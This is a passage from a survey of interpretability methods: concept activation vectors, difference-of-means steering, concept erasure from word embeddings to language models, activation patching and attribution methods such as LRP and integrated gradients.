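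Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point for brain imaging in 2014, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the weights the *filter* and the signal's own direction the *pattern*. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the recordings (which lists how much each pair of channels varies together) and dividing by the variance of the signal gives the pattern. For the six photographs, the covariance matrix has rows (2.92, 2.67) and (2.67, 2.67). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), and dividing by the label's variance of 0.25 gives (1, 0), the ruler's true direction.

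Standard software for brain research now includes this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because a classifier often gives weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with an example like the rulers. One brain connection carries a behaviour score minus some noise, and another carries only that noise. The best prediction adds the two with equal weights, although the second connection is unrelated to the behaviour.

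### Turning the regression around

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought the distinction to CAVs. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. They do the reverse and predict each neuron's activation from the label. With *t* = 1 for examples that have the concept and *t* = 0 for the rest, the model for neuron *j* is:

aⱼ ≈ bⱼ + hⱼt

Since *t* takes only two values, the fitted line makes only two predictions, bⱼ for examples without the concept and bⱼ + hⱼ for examples with it. The single number with the smallest squared error over a group is the group's mean. So bⱼ must be the mean without the concept, bⱼ + hⱼ must be the mean with it, and hⱼ is what remains when we subtract one from the other. Doing this for all neurons gives

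h = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This vector, the *Pattern-CAV*, equals the difference of means. For the photographs, it is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0). The regression concept vectors that Graziani and colleagues fitted to nucleus measurements are also filters, because they predict the measurement from the activations.

The 45-degree error is an extreme case. Real neurons also have noise of their own, so a detector that uses the second neuron to cancel the light also picks up that neuron's noise. Pahde and colleagues derive the weights that best balance these two effects. If each neuron's own noise has half the variance of the shared disturbance, their formula gives (1, −0.5), which is 27 degrees off.

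*FastCAV* reaches the same vector by another route. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, wanted to avoid the cost of training hundreds of classifiers on very large layers. They take the mean activation of the concept images, *m*₊, and subtract the mean of all the images. If a fraction *p* of the images show the concept and the others have mean *m*₋, the result is

m₊ − [p m₊ + (1 − p) m₋] = (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

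which is a positive multiple of the difference of means whatever the sizes of the two sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues work this out for equal sets, where the factor is one half. They then scale the vector to length one, so the factor disappears and FastCAV and Pattern-CAV are identical.

The FastCAV experiments show how much the two methods' directions differ in practice. Across seven image models, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for CAVs, was between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. It also varied less across new draws of random images. The similarity between runs was 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM. Part of this greater consistency comes from the set-up, because the concept images stayed fixed and the SVM's training procedure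 was random.

FastCAV detected concepts in new images about as accurately as the SVM, which seems to contradict the ruler example. The likely reason is that 120 images, 60 of the concept and 60 random, are too few to learn which disturbances to cancel when the layers output hundreds of thousands of numbers. Linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the disturbances explicitly, did much worse in the same experiments. Its accuracy on the model RegNetY was 0.63, compared with 0.97 for FastCAV.

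### Image models that rely on artefacts

Pahde and colleagues needed accurate directions to repair models that had learned to rely on artefacts in their training data. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer data set, so that a network could learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. Because they had inserted these artefacts themselves, they could run the same image through the network with and without one. They used the change in activation as the true direction and compared each CAV with it.

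The results in the network VGG16 follow the theory closely. In all 13 convolutional layers, the Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights, but the weights were better at separating images with the artefact from images without it.

To repair each network, they retrained it with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the CAV, which discourages the network from using the artefact. They then put the artefact into every test image. On the skin images, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 54% before the repair, 59% after a repair with the SVM's weights and 73% after one with the Pattern-CAV. The Pattern-CAV repair also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. In VGG16, the share of an attribution map that fell on the time stamp dropped from 62% to 55% with the SVM's weights and to 26% with the Pattern-CAV.

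The Pattern-CAV did worse than logistic regression weights when used to repair ResNet-18 on the X-rays, reaching 67% rather than 74%, possibly because other useful signals were correlated with brightness. For band-aids, a real artefact in the skin images, all the CAVs gave ResNet-18 the same accuracy. Pahde and colleagues recommend keeping the filter for deciding whether a concept is present.

### Making a language model treat false statements as true

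Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, encountered the same problem with language models. They wanted to find the direction that represents the truth of a simple statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", in Meta's Llama 2 models. They argue against logistic regression for the same reason as in the ruler example, which is that the classifier tilts away from the truth direction if a second feature lies at an angle to that direction and varies independently of truth. They use the difference of means instead and call the result a *mass-mean probe*.

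To detect truth in statements like those in the training data, they multiply this difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two groups. They prove that this gives the direction logistic regression would find when the data are normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups. This conversion from pattern to filter is the reverse of Haufe's.

The main test was an intervention. They computed directions from statements about cities, then moved the model's activations along them while it judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that, as measured by its own probe, one step turned the average false statement into the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change. An effect of 1 means it labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements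 "false" as confidently as it labelled false ones.

| Model and direction of change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 13 billion parameters, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion parameters, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 70 billion parameters, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The difference of means had a larger effect than the classifier weights in 14 of 16 comparisons across four sets of true and false training statements, even though the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Most of this advantage was in the smaller model, as the table shows.

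A control experiment by Marks and Tegmark also suggests that a direction can have a strong effect without representing the intended concept. They computed a direction from text that was unrelated to facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the smaller model, the difference of means from this text still had an effect of 0.70 in turning false to true. They suggest this happened because the true Spanish statements were also much more probable than the false ones. The difference of means can evidently capture a property that is only correlated with the concept and still steer the model well.

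### When the difference of means goes wrong

In the ruler example, the difference of means gave the right direction because rulers appeared equally often at every light level. If people instead tend to use rulers in bright rooms, so that the light is one unit higher on average in photographs with a ruler, the difference of means becomes (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the ruler direction (1, 0). The detector (1, −1) still cancels the light.

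*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image models, includes both kinds of data. It compares 16 ways of computing a CAV on three pretrained vision models, generally with 500 examples of each concept and 500 without it. For each image, it subtracts the part of the final representation that lies along the CAV and passes the rest to a small classifier trained for another task. Two of its measures are *collateral damage*, the accuracy lost on images that never contained the concept, and *steering disparity*, the share of the harm done by an artefact that remains after the subtraction. Both are ideally 0.

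For steering disparity, they used the vision model SigLIP and image pairs that differed only in an added watermark, which balances every other property exactly. When they put the watermark for huskies on pictures of cats, 39% of the harm remained after removal with the SVM's weights and 11% after removal with the difference of means. In a second test, with the church watermark on pictures of goldfish, the figures were 69% and 19%. The SVM was a much better detector in the second test, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97 against 0.77. This shows the trade-off between filter and pattern, since the SVM detected better but removing its direction left more of the harm. With blurred or noisy images, about 90% or more of the harm remained after removal with either method.

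On ordinary photographs of faces, the ranking reversed. The classifier predicted whether the data set labelled a person male, and the concepts were 39 other attributes. With the vision model DINOv2, the SVM caused 0.02 points of collateral damage and the difference of means caused 15.3. Facial attributes are strongly correlated. Nearly every face with a moustache is labelled male, for example, so the average face with a moustache differs from the average face without one in much more than the moustache. As a result, the difference-of-means vectors for different concepts overlapped heavily, with a concept's highest cosine similarity to any other averaging 0.82, compared with 0.17 for the SVM.

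These figures don't show that the SVM is safer for removing a concept from faces, because Zaigrajew and colleagues had no matched pairs of faces and so could measure the damage but not whether the attribute was gone. A vector that removes little also does little damage, and in the watermark tests the SVM left much of the effect in place. The better remedy is to collect matched examples, as steering researchers do when they write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

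The corresponding benchmark for language models is *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. Its best-known result is in its subtitle, "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Zaigrajew and colleagues moved to images partly because such benchmarks are hard to interpret. Steering text requires choosing a strength, layer and word position, and another language model usually scores the result. AxBench also combines several scores with a harmonic mean, which Zaigrajew and colleagues argue may bias the choice of strength.

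### Who cited whom

| Paper | Haufe and colleagues | TCAV | Pahde and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahde and colleagues | yes | yes | – | no |
| Marks and Tegmark | no | no | no | – |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Pahde and colleagues credit the brain-imaging paper for the idea behind Pattern-CAV and also follow *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2018), which had applied the idea to attribution. Sven Dähne, who had co-written the brain-imaging paper, and Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, both co-wrote the 2018 paper. The idea therefore reached XAI through people who worked in brain imaging and XAI, but researchers continued to derive CAVs from classifier weights for years afterwards.

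In the FastCAV paper, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite Pattern-CAV as a method that reduces the influence of unrelated patterns. They don't mention that the two methods yield the same vector, and they leave Pattern-CAV out of their comparison. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that FastCAV, Pattern-CAV and the plain difference of means gave nearly identical results, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They then proved the three equivalent for equal sets of examples.

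Related work on repairing image models shows the same citation pattern. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that several communities pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members.

Marks and Tegmark cite neither the brain-imaging work nor the XAI work, and there is no evidence that they knew of either. They credit the 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, which shares two authors with the TCAV paper and had already shifted a language model's activations by a difference of means. They trace the mathematics to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, as Schmalwasser and colleagues do for FastCAV.

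## Removing a concept: from gender bias in word embeddings to language models

Researchers can also delete a concept by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the concept's vector. This technique comes from fairness research that aimed to stop language software from treating words such as "nurse" as female. By 2025, AI safety researchers were applying nearly the same formula to language models that screen job applicants, and they cited most of the important fairness papers.

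### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word embeddings that were trained on Google News and represented each word as 300 numbers. The arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" also led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They generated 150 he–she analogies from the embedding. For 29 of these, at least half of the crowd workers who rated the analogy judged it to be a gender stereotype.

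Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a rough gender direction, but single pairs are unreliable. "Man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed their first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. With this direction scaled to length one and called *g*, they changed the vector *w* of every word that ought to be neutral:

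w′ = w − (w · g)g

They then rescaled the result to length one. Words such as "queen" kept their gender.

Suppose word vectors have two dimensions, with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0), so the gender direction *g* is (1, 0). The second number is high for words from texts about caring and low for words from texts about commanding. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), its projection on *g* is 0.6. Subtracting (0.6, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. "Captain", at (−0.8, −0.6), becomes (0, −1). Each word is now equally far from "she" and "he", but the second number still separates the stereotypically female word from the stereotypically male one.

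Bolukbasi and colleagues called such associations *indirect bias*. In their embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But they calculated this share from how much the similarity changed when they removed *g*, so the measure misses any gender association that lies in other directions.

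### What remained after the subtraction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words, measured by their original projections onto the gender direction, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98% before debiasing.

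The reason is the same as in the two-dimensional example. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still surrounded by "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A second method trained new embeddings to concentrate gender in a single number that could be removed, but the classifier was even more accurate on what remained (97%). Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's gender could still learn to favour words with male associations.

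Some of this recovery is unavoidable. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are also close in meaning, so removing every trace of the stereotype from an embedding would remove some of that meaning too. The test still shows that a zero projection on the gender direction is poor evidence that the bias is gone.

### Removing many directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, introduced one of the answers, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP learns from data which directions to remove. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict gender, then subtract from each vector its projection onto the classifier's weights, so that classifier can no longer predict gender. They train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

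After 35 rounds of the method on a set of word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network was still 85% accurate. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the 2019 tests, clusters no longer matched gender, but the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours had only fallen from 0.85 to 0.73. They write that the method does not protect an attribute from nonlinear classifiers.

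They then used INLP on a classifier that predicts people's professions from online biographies. With representations from the language model BERT, the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

INLP needs many rounds partly because it removes the direction of a classifier's weights rather than the difference of means. In the ruler photographs from the previous section, the best detector was (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the average of the two neurons, whose values are 0, 2 and 4 without a ruler and 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 with one, so a second classifier can still do better than chance. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only the second neuron, whose values are 0, 2 and 4 in both groups, so one step is enough.

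*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirmed this for gender in word embeddings. A single projection based on the group means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embedding less. However, INLP did better on one standard test of stereotyped associations.

### Whether the model used the information

Removing a property can also show whether a model relies on it, which a probe alone cannot show. In *amnesic probing*, researchers remove a property from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with INLP on BERT's final representations. The unmodified model predicted the right word from these representations 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

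| Information removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |

BERT evidently needs part-of-speech information, since removing it lowered performance by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by only about 4. A probe could also detect whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information did no harm. This resembles the age arrow in the mole network, which an observer could read although it did not affect the score. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with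 how much removal hurt performance.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 of them at random did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the missing labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

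### LEACE and equal means

INLP had no proof that it removed as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues supplied one in 2023 with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a two-valued concept exactly when the average activation is the same with and without it. Among all linear edits that achieve this (including those that add a constant), LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

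r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part along the difference between the two rescaled group means, and *W*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

If we add "receptionist" at (0.8, 0.6) and "boss" at (−0.6, −0.8) to the two-dimensional example, the female-stereotyped words average (0.7, 0.7) and the male-stereotyped ones (−0.7, −0.7). LEACE therefore removes the diagonal between these averages rather than the "she" axis. This moves "nurse" and "captain" to (−0.1, 0.1), and "receptionist" and "boss" to (0.1, −0.1). No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can now recover the stereotype, though points in real data rarely coincide like this.

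The guarantee covers only predictors that compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Suppose that after erasure one group's activations are −2 and 2 and the other's are −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression fitted to these points gives all four the same score. A neural network can still separate the groups perfectly by their distance from 0. The guarantee also concerns average training loss rather than accuracy, so a threshold set by hand at 1.5 still classifies three of the four points correctly. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser.

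Belrose and colleagues demonstrated LEACE on two problems that amnesic probing and INLP had addressed: measuring how much language models rely on parts of speech, and reducing gender bias in BERT's representations. To measure reliance on parts of speech, they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*.

### From fairness to safety research

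LEACE had authors from both communities. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, co-wrote it with Nora Belrose and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. Belrose was also working on a problem from AI alignment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) is about how to find out what a model knows when its answers are misleading. EleutherAI then used the LEACE theorem in a blog post to help explain why Marks and Tegmark could change a model's judgements of truth with a difference of means.

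Samuel Marks, by then at Anthropic, later applied such directions to discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. But when the prompt also described a real company or limited interviews to the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

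Karvonen and Marks computed the difference between the mean activations for two groups, scaled it to get a direction *u* of length one, and edited every activation *v*:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

With *b* = 0, this is the formula from 2016. They instead set *b* halfway between the groups' average projections. If those averages are 5 and 3, the edit sets every activation's projection onto *u* to 4, a value in the model's usual range, while the 2016 formula would set it to 0. In early trials, setting the projection to zero left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

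The edit always reduced the gap to under 2.5 percentage points, and usually to under one. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

Karvonen and Marks cite the 2016 paper, INLP and LEACE, and describe their method as closely linked to this earlier work on erasure. They explain that they did not use LEACE because it would need a label for the concept at every word. Their work openly extends the earlier research, and the method transferred successfully. An author of the earlier method also worked on the later one, which helped because nobody had to find the fairness literature from outside.

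They did not cite Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 warning or train a classifier to look for race or gender in the edited activations. This matters less than it would for word embeddings, because they set out to change decisions rather than to erase the concepts, and they measured the decisions. They also ran one test related to Gonen and Goldberg's concern, in which they replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference too, although it was computed from other data. Other indirect cues in a résumé might still affect decisions, and training a classifier would have given some idea of how much information about race and gender remained after the edit.

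Researchers who want to remove knowledge from a model, rather than make it ignore an attribute, also cite the fairness research. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the 2016 paper, INLP and LEACE among its forerunners, and criticises existing methods for removing knowledge because the erasure is often shallow.

### Recovering erased concepts in 2025 and 2026

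In response to this warning, much recent work on erasure addresses nonlinear recovery. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) almost fully removed gender from word embeddings and found that recovery became steadily harder as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much less useful the representations become at each stage of removal. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), users have had to choose between linear methods with proofs and nonlinear methods that work better but lack them. The paper offers a nonlinear method with a proof that relies on assumptions about the whole population from which the data come.

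LEACE has also been applied to medical imaging, where hospitals may want to share a model's representations of X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested it on photographs of faces with four vision models. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random image with the erased attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, it scored about 0.55, and a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

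Their chest X-rays show a further problem. The permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the secret was whether the patient had a chest tube, which treats it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE has to make those averages equal, either by destroying the score or by lowering it for images with a tube relative to others with the same diagnosis. In the second case, anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to guess who had a tube. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the task and the secret are associated.

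Ravfogel and colleagues had seen part of this in 2020, when they noted that gender might be hidden across a whole data set but still readable among the nurses. In their classifier experiments, they trained each round of INLP on a single class, such as one profession. Similarly, He and colleagues adapted LEACE by equalising the averages within each diagnosis. With ordinary LEACE, a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73, but with the adapted version it fell only to 0.87. Neither version hid the tubes from nonlinear classifiers, which still detected them among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring about 0.77.

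## Activation patching and attribution: testing which internal parts matter

Amnesic probing deletes a property from a model's activations and measures what the model can no longer do. In *activation patching*, an analyst instead runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and sees how the output changes. NLP researchers published two versions of this method in 2020, but a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability later credited it to a paper from 2022. Because patching is slow, mechanistic researchers developed a shortcut based on gradients, which XAI researchers had long used for saliency maps.

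### One sentence pair and one neuron

Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. *Causal mediation analysis* separates the drug's direct effect on health from its effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, using definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. The wording of the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

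Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Given "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure three effects of changing "nurse" to "man":

- The *total effect* is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The *indirect effect* of a neuron is the change when the sentence still says "nurse" but the neuron has the value it takes for "man".
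- The *direct effect* is the change when the sentence says "man" but the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse".

Suppose, using invented figures, that giving one neuron its "man" value raises the ratio for the nurse sentence from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 0.28 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 1. If the man sentence has a ratio of 12.6 with the neuron held at its "nurse" value, the direct effect is 12.6 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 89. The two effects add up to 90 rather than the total effect of 93, because the neuron's influence depends on the rest of the network. For attention heads in GPT-2, the two effects did add up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is far from linear.

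Activation patching measures the indirect effect. This measurement is easier in a network than in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Vig and colleagues tested the neurons with 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. Patching about 4% of the neurons in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them. They tested the attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" when "she" was changed to "he". Patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching them all. In an untrained GPT-2, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads, and the total effect on the profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model.

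The neurons also worked together much more than the heads did. The effects of patching them one by one added up to only 4, but patching them all at once had an effect of 112. A search that tests one neuron at a time can miss most of what a group of neurons does.

*What Changed?* (2022) brought the method back to fairness research, using it to examine models fine-tuned to reduce bias. It reports that the total effect fell and that the neurons in the first two layers changed most. This is consistent with the original study, in which the word embeddings and first layer had the strongest neuron effects.

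### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

A large indirect effect shows that a part matters, but not what it represents. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used swaps to test a specific hypothesis about what an activation stores.

They studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses this, so "not move" implies "not dance". A BERT model trained on a standard data set got 94% of such examples right without negation and 2% with it, which suggests that it ignored the word "not". After further training on negated examples, it got 90% of new ones right. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned this two-step algorithm:

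1. Store which of the two words is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the answer that this relation would give.

If BERT does this, some activation must store the relation. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers". Copying in the activation from a pair in which the more specific word comes first, such as "pugs" and "dogs", should make BERT classify the second sentence as not following from the first. Copying from a pair with the same relation as plants and flowers should not change the output. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention*.

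They used a random sample of swaps to choose the most promising of 36 locations in the network, then tried every pairing of their 2,678 examples there, about 7 million swaps. BERT behaved exactly as the algorithm predicts within four groups of examples, which contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

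Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples and only 13 of the data set's 69 more specific words. The search could have missed larger groups, and BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other examples. The evidence supports little, if anything, beyond the title's claim that models "partially embed" the theory.

Geiger and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues for their gender study and for the point that a probe cannot show whether a model uses what the probe finds. Researchers still use interchange interventions. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies the same problem of negation in large language models and notes that the earlier studies examined models trained specifically for the task.

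### How the ROME paper got the credit

Most mechanistic interpretability researchers seem to have met the technique in a study of factual knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
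2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the words "The Space Needle" makes the model likely to get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but one internal activation gets its clean value back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately, rather than from attention. Meng and colleagues then developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for editing facts in those layers, which gave the paper its nickname.

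They call the three-run procedure *causal tracing* and present it as a case of causal mediation analysis, crediting both Pearl and Vig and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both studies. In the terms set out at the start, this is an acknowledged extension. The procedure differs mainly in using noise where the earlier work used a second sentence.

Nanda's guide for newcomers nevertheless describes activation patching as "A technique introduced in the ROME paper". Saphra and Wiegreffe corrected this, naming the two studies from 2020 as the first to apply the technique to neural networks. They also noticed that the guide counts activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excludes ROME, which uses it.

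The mistake did not come from a wish to hide the earlier work. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda describes first coming across the technique in the ROME paper and names the study by Vig and colleagues as the earliest similar work. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) also cites that study. But a newcomer who had read only the guide would have had no reason to look for anything before 2022.

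Activation patching has many names, which made its history harder to follow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among the alternatives. The original framework, causal mediation analysis, has more recently regained some prominence. *The quest for the right mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of mechanistic interpretability around it. Belinkov and David Bau, who also worked on ROME, are among the co-authors.

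### Dividing a score among the inputs

While NLP researchers were intervening on networks, XAI researchers had been working out how to divide an output among its inputs. This is easy in a linear model, because each input contributes its value times its weight. For a network, the gradient can replace the weight, which gives *gradient times input*. In the mole network from the beginning, the inputs were darkness 1 and raggedness 2, the gradient was (3, 1) and the score was 5. Darkness gets 3 × 1 = 3 and raggedness gets 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to the score.

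*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from a classifier's score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* so that people could check an image classifier's reasoning and experts would have more information to work with.

At each layer, LRP divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the mole network, the two neurons output 3 and 1, and the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, so the first neuron gets a relevance of 6 and the second −1. Darkness contributed 1 of the first neuron's 3 and raggedness contributed 2, so darkness gets 2 of the 6 and raggedness gets 4. The second neuron subtracted a darkness of 1 from a raggedness of 2, so its −1 divides into +1 for darkness and −2 for raggedness. In total, darkness gets 3 and raggedness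 gets 2, the same as with gradient times input.

LRP gives different results under other rules. The ε-rule increases the size of each denominator by a small number ε, which reduces the relevance that passes through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1 at both layers, darkness and raggedness in the mole network each get about 1.67, so neither ranks above the other, and a third of the score is no longer assigned to any input. LRP is a family of methods, and an analyst has to choose a rule for each kind of layer.

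Researchers applied LRP to very different kinds of data. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule, with ε = 1, in the final layer of networks that classify tissue images. Its heatmaps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applied LRP to the way people walk. In 2017, *What is relevant in a text document?* used LRP to score the words that led a classifier to its decision, long before anyone applied the method to large language models.

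*Integrated gradients* deals with a weakness of the plain gradient, which describes the network only at the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a black image. They take the gradient at many points on the straight line between the two and average it:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average gradient with respect to xᵢ along the line)

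The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, matters when the score itself is used, for example to set insurance premiums. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that economists already knew the formula, which Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 as a way to share the costs of a joint project.

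They used the method to debug networks, to extract rules from a text model and to show doctors which part of an image had led to a prediction. In *Case Study*, Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) applied it to a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, hoping that the highlighted areas would help to find lesions. They also computed attributions for intermediate layers, so attribution to a network's internal parts was already in use in medical XAI in 2017.

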